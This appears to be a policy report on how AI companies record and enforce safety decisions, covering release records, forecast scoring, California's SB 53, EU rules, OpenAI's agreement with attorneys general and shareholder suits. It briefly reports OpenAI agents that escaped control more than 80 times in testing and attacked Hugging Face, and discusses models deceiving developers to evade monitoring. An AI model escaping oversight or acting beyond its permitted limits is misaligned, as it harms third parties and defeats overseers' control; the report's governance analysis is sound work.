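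The most damaging document is usually a warning that nobody answered. If an engineer writes that the monitoring misses attacks, and the company then documents a test of the monitoring and a decision to fix it, the record may help the company's defence. Requiring a written reply to every serious objection therefore makes such objections less risky to record.

Some companies copy lawyers into sensitive discussions because US law generally protects requests for legal advice from disclosure. But copying in a lawyer does not turn a safety review into legal advice, and treating reviews as legal secrets makes it harder to share them with staff who could learn from them. A better remedy is for lawmakers to limit the use of safety reviews as evidence in lawsuits, which an AI company cannot do itself. In US aviation, for example, people suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety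 Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual findings.

### Keeping dangerous details out of the wrong hands

A good record of a release decision may help attackers, because it describes the attacks that worked in testing and the gaps in monitoring. The company can put these details in a separate annex. For example, it might write in the main record that testers got past the filters in 3 of 200 attempts, and explain how in the annex. Directors can weigh that result without knowing the method, but at least one independent reviewer should read the annex to check that the main record summarizes it fairly.

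The company can also make it possible to prove later that nobody changed the record, without showing it to outsiders now. On the day of the decision, it can give an outside trustee a cryptographic hash of the record, which is a short code that software computes from the text. Changing even one character produces a different code, so an investigator can later compute the code again and check that it matches. If the record is long and unpredictable, nobody can in practice work out its contents from the code. The investigator can't tell from the code whether the record was complete or truthful when it was written.

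### A record of one release decision

In this invented example, a committee of five decides whether to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 2 March | Offer the model to all customers through the company's servers from 16 March |
| Options | Release to all customers; a 60-day trial with 40 vetted security teams; four more weeks of tests |
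| Main evidence | Monitoring caught 46 of 50 staged attacks; outside testers spent two weeks trying to get round the model's refusals and failed |
| Missing evidence | Monitoring tests in languages other than English |
| Estimates, written before the discussion | Chance that an outsider finds a reliable way round the refusals within 60 days: 10, 10, 15, 20 and 40 per cent |
| Objection | Head of security testing: all 50 staged attacks were in English, so monitoring may miss many others |
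| Reply | Head of monitoring: staff will stage 50 attacks in five other languages by 12 March |
| Votes | Four for release; the head of security testing against, in favour of the 60-day trial |
| Events that reopen the decision | Monitoring catches fewer than 40 of the 50 new attacks; someone finds a reliable way round the refusals; a customer uses the model in a successful attack; the company trains the model further |
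| Person responsible | The deputy head of safety watches for these events and can suspend access |
| Readers | Full record: the committee, the board and an outside reviewer, before 16 March. Version without test methods: all staff |

The separate estimates are more informative than their average of 19 per cent, which would hide that the head of security testing thinks a bypass is four times as likely as two of the others do. Someone should ask why their estimates differ before the vote. The 14 days between the decision and the release leave time for the board to object and for the new monitoring test to change the result.

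### Scoring the estimates

After the 60 days, the company can score each estimate with a method the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The company records the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that number from the estimate, and squares the result. Lower scores are better.

| Estimate | Score if nobody finds a way round | Score if someone does |
|---|---|---|
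| 10 per cent | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| 40 per cent | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |

A single result means little. If the true chance was 20 per cent, the person who said 10 per cent will score better four times out of five, even though both were wrong. Over many similar decisions, that person would average 0.17 and the other 0.20, while someone who always said 20 per cent would average 0.16. People can therefore expect their best score by giving their honest estimate rather than exaggerating in either direction.

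Scoring forecasts works poorly for rare disasters. If one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, both will score almost perfectly until it happens. A company should instead score estimates of more common events that may give early warning, such as successful attacks on its filters. Someone other than the forecasters should decide whether each event occurred, since a team can improve its score by not looking for problems. The company will also learn less about models it holds back, because it never sees how customers would have used them.

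### Anthropic gives fewer employees the full report

In July 2026, Anthropic gave up some scrutiny for secrecy when it cut the guaranteed readership of its unredacted Risk Reports to 200 employees. It acknowledged that some of the information it might restrict could be "material to our risk assessment", so employees who no longer see everything may miss facts that affect the conclusion as well as technical details.

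The change could still be sensible, because it could remove most of the risk of a leak while keeping most of the scrutiny. To use invented numbers, if 2,000 employees could read the report and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 per cent. With 200 readers, it would be about 18 per cent. If each reader also had a 1 in 100 chance of noticing and reporting a misleading passage, at least one of the 2,000 would almost certainly do so, and the chance with 200 readers would still be about 87 per cent.

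The result depends on who the 200 are. If they mostly work for managers who want the release, and each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of speaking up, the chance that anyone does falls to 18 per cent. Anthropic could include people who work on the relevant safeguards and choose others at random from different teams. Because the minimum is a fixed number, the share of staff who must see the full report will shrink as the company grows.

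The smaller readership may also improve the report for those who still receive it, because drafters who know that fewer people will read it can include sensitive evidence they might otherwise have left out. Outsiders cannot tell whether drafters have done this.

The same update required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from the public version, but the policy states no such duty for the version that regular staff receive. Marking each gap in that version and giving a general reason would at least tell employees what to ask about. When Anthropic uses external reviewers, they can make up for some of the lost scrutiny, because they may see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. But the update also clarified that different reviewers can read different sections. If one section relies on monitoring that another describes as unreliable, a reviewer who reads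 only one could miss the contradiction, so at least one reviewer should read the whole report.

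## Who can make a company keep to its procedures?

The people who write a company's safety procedures can usually waive or rewrite them. OpenAI's chief executive can change its Preparedness Framework unless the board intervenes, and Anthropic's board need only consult the outside trustees before amending its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise is firmer if someone else can enforce it. California now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the developers write those frameworks themselves and can leave out their most demanding promises. State attorneys general have additional power over OpenAI because in 2025 it signed an agreement with California that it cannot end alone.

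### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, reviews its protections before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, secures its weights, and makes sure staff follow the rules. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

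SB 53 requires the companies it covers to follow their frameworks, review them every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. It does not require advance notice, so a company that weakens its framework on 1 March can wait until 31 March to tell the public.

Almost all of these duties concern procedure. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and gives no official the power to block a release. If a framework promises that three senior people will review the tests of every new model, the company breaks the law by skipping the review, but not by holding the review and then making a terrible decision. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

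California's SB 53 enforces whatever promises a company puts in its framework, and OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as that document. Both define the top level of cyber capability in almost the same words. But Not For Private Gain points out that only the Preparedness Framework includes the promise to halt further development at that level. The Frontier Governance Framework also deals mainly with released models, and covers internal use only in some cases. OpenAI could therefore probably break its promise to halt without violating the framework that California can enforce.

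Anthropic makes a similar division, calling its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary" and dealing with legal requirements in separate documents. There are innocent reasons for this. The laws use their own definitions of risk, and a company may be more willing to try a strict rule if a slip would not lead to a fine. But as a result, the state can enforce the legal minimum much more easily than the promises that go beyond it.

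SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether OpenAI had to report the attack would depend largely on a judgement about deception and risk, which the company would make first.

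### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, the act resembles SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules are already in force and give regulators much more power.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
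| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

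The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must record each change to the framework and the reason for it, and keep their main technical and safety documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. In 2036, an investigator in Europe could still read a company's original justification for releasing a model in 2026. SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years.

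The Code also comes close to imposing a duty about outcomes, because signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the company chooses the criteria and does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. The Commission's real power over outcomes comes from the Act itself, which lets it demand documents, test a model, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Such an order would work well for a model on the company's own servers but badly for one whose weights have been published.

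The size of the fines matters because following a procedure can be expensive. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $100 million by delaying a release for a month to finish a promised review. A $1 million fine would barely affect the decision, even if it were certain. The largest EU fine would be $600 million, so even a one-in-five chance of it would cost $120 million on average, more than the delay. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company may also worry about its reputation. But on these figures, California's penalty works mainly as a public finding that the company broke its word.

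### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it wanted to restructure its business in 2024, it had to deal with Attorneys General Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, both officials agreed not to object to a new structure in which the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions.

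The most important safety terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI concern who decides and for what reasons. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the OpenAI business's actions on safety and security. It can halt even a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair cannot be a director of the business but can attend all of that board's meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. When those directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

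These powers go beyond those in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote before the agreement. The framework lets executives act without waiting for the committee, but the approval right appears to make them wait on at least some decisions. Outsiders cannot tell which ones, because OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the right or explained what it counts as a matter of "safety and security".

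OpenAI cannot end the California agreement on its own, because that requires the written consent of both sides. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. It must give at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the business, or the loss of its right to appoint the business's directors. The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the notice at the nonprofit's expense.

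The attorney general gets meaningful notice but no veto. If the experts took two weeks to find a serious problem, the attorney general would have one week left to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court but lists no penalties, so a judge would have to decide the consequences of a breach.

### Has OpenAI kept the agreement?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain went through 20 of these commitments and rated OpenAI's compliance using public information.

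| Rating | Number of commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee can halt releases, and has formally requested two delays |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual approval right remains in place |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | A second director serves only the nonprofit |

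The critics did not find any commitment that OpenAI had clearly broken. Their evidence on the mission rule is indirect, because a serious security failure does not show that directors were thinking about profits. Their point about resources is stronger, because the committee's members are part-time directors and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the business "ensures safety". That is an odd description of the body that is supposed to have the final say on safety, but Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark does not prove that the nonprofit has given up its oversight.

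The eight "presumed" ratings show how little the public can check. An attorney general can find out more through regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and, if necessary, a subpoena. Tyler Whitmer, the report's first-named author, is also a lawyer for groups suing OpenAI. That is a reason to read the report's judgements with some care, although it gives OpenAI credit on several points.

Critics have also asked Bonta to enforce rules on conflicts of interest. According to ArcaMax, the group EyesOnOpenAI wrote to his office in 2026 about shares that Altman and three other current or former OpenAI directors held in Cerebras, a company that does business with OpenAI. The group argued that these holdings triggered both OpenAI's disclosure policy and California's legal procedure for approving transactions in which a charity's directors have a personal stake. These are allegations, and the California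 law may not govern a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta went further after the attack on Hugging Face. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its title cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and do not mention AI.

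The older unfair competition law bans deceptive business practices, so it can apply to voluntary promises that SB 53 does not cover. Breaking an internal policy is not automatically illegal, but a company that advertises the policy while ignoring it may be misleading its customers. California would have to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, which is harder than proving that the company skipped a step.

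The dispute is also about records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, a state with legal power to demand documents had still not seen the internal discussions that would show who decided to keep the evaluations running.

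OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI has done nothing since July, but it does not address whether the company's earlier assurances were true. The state's claims remain unproven.

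California wants up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, along with restitution and any profits from the conduct. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalties could be enormous if the court counted each misleading message to a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

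A court order could matter more than the money. A judge might, for example, require OpenAI to run its monitoring software on every cybersecurity evaluation and to have a named officer approve any restart after a security failure. OpenAI's executives could not waive these requirements themselves, because ignoring them would be contempt of court. They would have to ask the judge to change them.

Private groups are also suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, seek court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs cannot collect the law's civil penalties, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. In 2023, California's Supreme Court made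 that requirement easier for organisations to meet when it held that staff time spent responding to an unlawful practice can count as a loss.

Companies may promise less if they can be sued for breaking their promises. Anthropic already describes the goals in its public safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and a cautious lawyer might want every company to describe its whole safety policy that way. Lawmakers can limit this retreat by specifying what a safety framework must contain. SB 53 does so only loosely, since a company must describe its approach to each required subject but can choose the approach.

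### What shareholders can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations, whose shareholders can sue directors for breaching their duties to the company. Two Delaware cases show how far such a suit could challenge a decision about safety.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to two, that the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves before approving its sale. They approved it in a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had not seen the merger agreement or any study of the company's value. The court ruled against them even though the buyer had offered $55 a share, well above the market price of about $37.

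The court objected to how the directors decided, not only to the price. Directors who approved the publication of a model's weights after a 20-minute talk, without reading the test results, would be open to the same criticism. However, they would be unlikely to owe damages. In 1986 Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. A shareholder could still ask a judge to stop a careless decision, but only if they learned of it in time.

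*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems, even though tests had repeatedly found contamination. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor "mission critical" risks, such as food safety at a company that sells only food. Directors who don't try are acting in bad faith, so protection against claims of carelessness does not cover them. Blue Bell's directors and officers later settled for $60 million.

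For a company that builds dangerous models, safety is surely "mission critical" too. But a *Marchand* claim is much stronger against a board with no safety procedure than against one with a weak procedure. OpenAI has a safety committee that meets and has delayed models, so a shareholder would have to show that the committee existed only on paper or that directors consciously ignored serious warnings. If nobody told the committee about the agents' behaviour in May and June 2026, that would help the directors on the second point, though it would raise the question of why the reporting system failed.

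Shareholders can get evidence by inspecting company records, which is how the Blue Bell plaintiff learned what was missing from the board's minutes. They need a proper purpose and, if they want to investigate wrongdoing, a credible basis for suspecting it. In 2025 Delaware limited these inspections mostly to formal documents, such as minutes and papers that the board received. If a company kept no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which may include directors' emails.

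Directors of a public benefit corporation have extra duties that hardly anyone can enforce. They must balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but those people cannot sue if the balance is wrong. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue, which in a private company worth $500 billion means owning $10 billion of shares. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2 per cent. At Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, a pension fund with $2 million of shares could now sue. It would still probably lose, because the law protects any balance that informed directors with no personal stake could reasonably have struck.

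OpenAI's charter is stricter because it requires directors to ignore profits on safety questions. Most shareholders have little reason to enforce that rule, because it puts safety ahead of their returns. The nonprofit has the best reason to enforce it and can remove the business's directors. But as of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the business's board, so its directors would mostly have been disciplining themselves.

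### Audits, trustees and staff

A company can also hire someone to check whether it follows its procedures. Anthropic's policy calls for a compliance review about once a year, but it does not commit the company to publishing the result, or specify who chooses the reviewer or what happens if the reviewer finds a breach. The policy sets stricter rules for the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, who must be independent and publish their findings. Anthropic could apply the same rules to the compliance review with little risk, because a finding such as "the company published two analyses late" reveals nothing dangerous.

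A reviewer should sample routine decisions but check every decision that the company cannot undo, because a random sample can easily miss a single skipped step. Suppose a company made 100 decisions in a year and skipped a required step in ten of them. A reviewer who examines 20 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. But if the company skipped the step only once, for its most important release, the chance of finding it is 20 per cent.

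Anthropic's trustees have a stronger remedy than an auditor has, because they can, within limits, remove directors. Removing a director would be a drastic response to a late report, but milder steps, such as requesting an outside review, do not force the company to change a decision.

Internal safety teams are often the first to know that someone has broken a rule, so their independence matters as well. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) notes that OpenAI's board relies on safety advisers for information about the company's leaders, but those leaders appoint the advisers. Caputo proposes protections like those at independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would have to confirm the advisers' appointments, nobody could dismiss them without good cause, and their budget would not depend on the company's growth. Caputo concedes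 that this would slow the company down and still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

Staff need protection if they report a breach. If Anthropic confirms a reported breach that involves a material safety risk, its policy is that it must promptly tell the board but only "may" tell the public. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to punish staff who work on critical safety risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

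Suppose a tester loses her job a week after reporting that managers had skipped a promised evaluation. If she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, a demanding standard that makes her case much easier to win. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. An engineer on another team who reported the same skipped evaluation would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected illegality but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law.

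### Procedure for show

The enforcers described here tend to check whether a procedure exists and whether the company followed it, but a procedure can exist without changing much. American civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do about it. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that employers responded by setting up visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how managers treated people, while others had little effect.

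Judges then began to treat these signs of compliance as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to defer to employers' procedures without asking whether they worked. In this way, employers helped to define what the law required of them. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims. They had to show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment, usually with a policy and a complaints procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure.

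Edelman's pattern could also occur in AI safety law, because the law's central terms are vague, few judges or officials can evaluate a model, and outsiders can't see most failures. SB 53 goes further than civil rights law did by openly having companies write the standard they must meet. *Marchand* also encourages boards to create a safety committee whose minutes will look good in court. The pattern would repeat if a judge accepted the existence of OpenAI's committee as proof of adequate oversight without asking whether anyone had told the committee about the escaped agents.

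California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's published assurances as evidence against it. A company that never describes its monitoring can't mislead anyone about it, but once it describes a procedure, even one adopted largely for show, an enforcer can compare that description with what the company actually does. But Attorney General Rob Bonta sued after an attack that another company discovered and reported to the police. An enforcer may be much easier to satisfy when a company has had no public disaster and the enforcer sees only its paperwork.

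Some of these procedures do have an effect. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Training managers about bias did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Making a committee or a dedicated member of staff responsible for progress worked much better, and other programmes worked better where someone had that responsibility. These results concern hiring and promotion, so they may not carry over to model releases, but they suggest that an auditor should check whether someone is responsible for progress before counting policies.

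An auditor could also ask for every case in the past year in which a review delayed, changed or stopped something. If reviewers approved the original plan in all 40 of a company's release reviews, the plans might all have been good, or the reviewers might have missed flaws. The auditor could test the reviewers by giving them a plan with a serious flaw, such as test results from the wrong version of the model, and seeing whether anyone noticed before signing.
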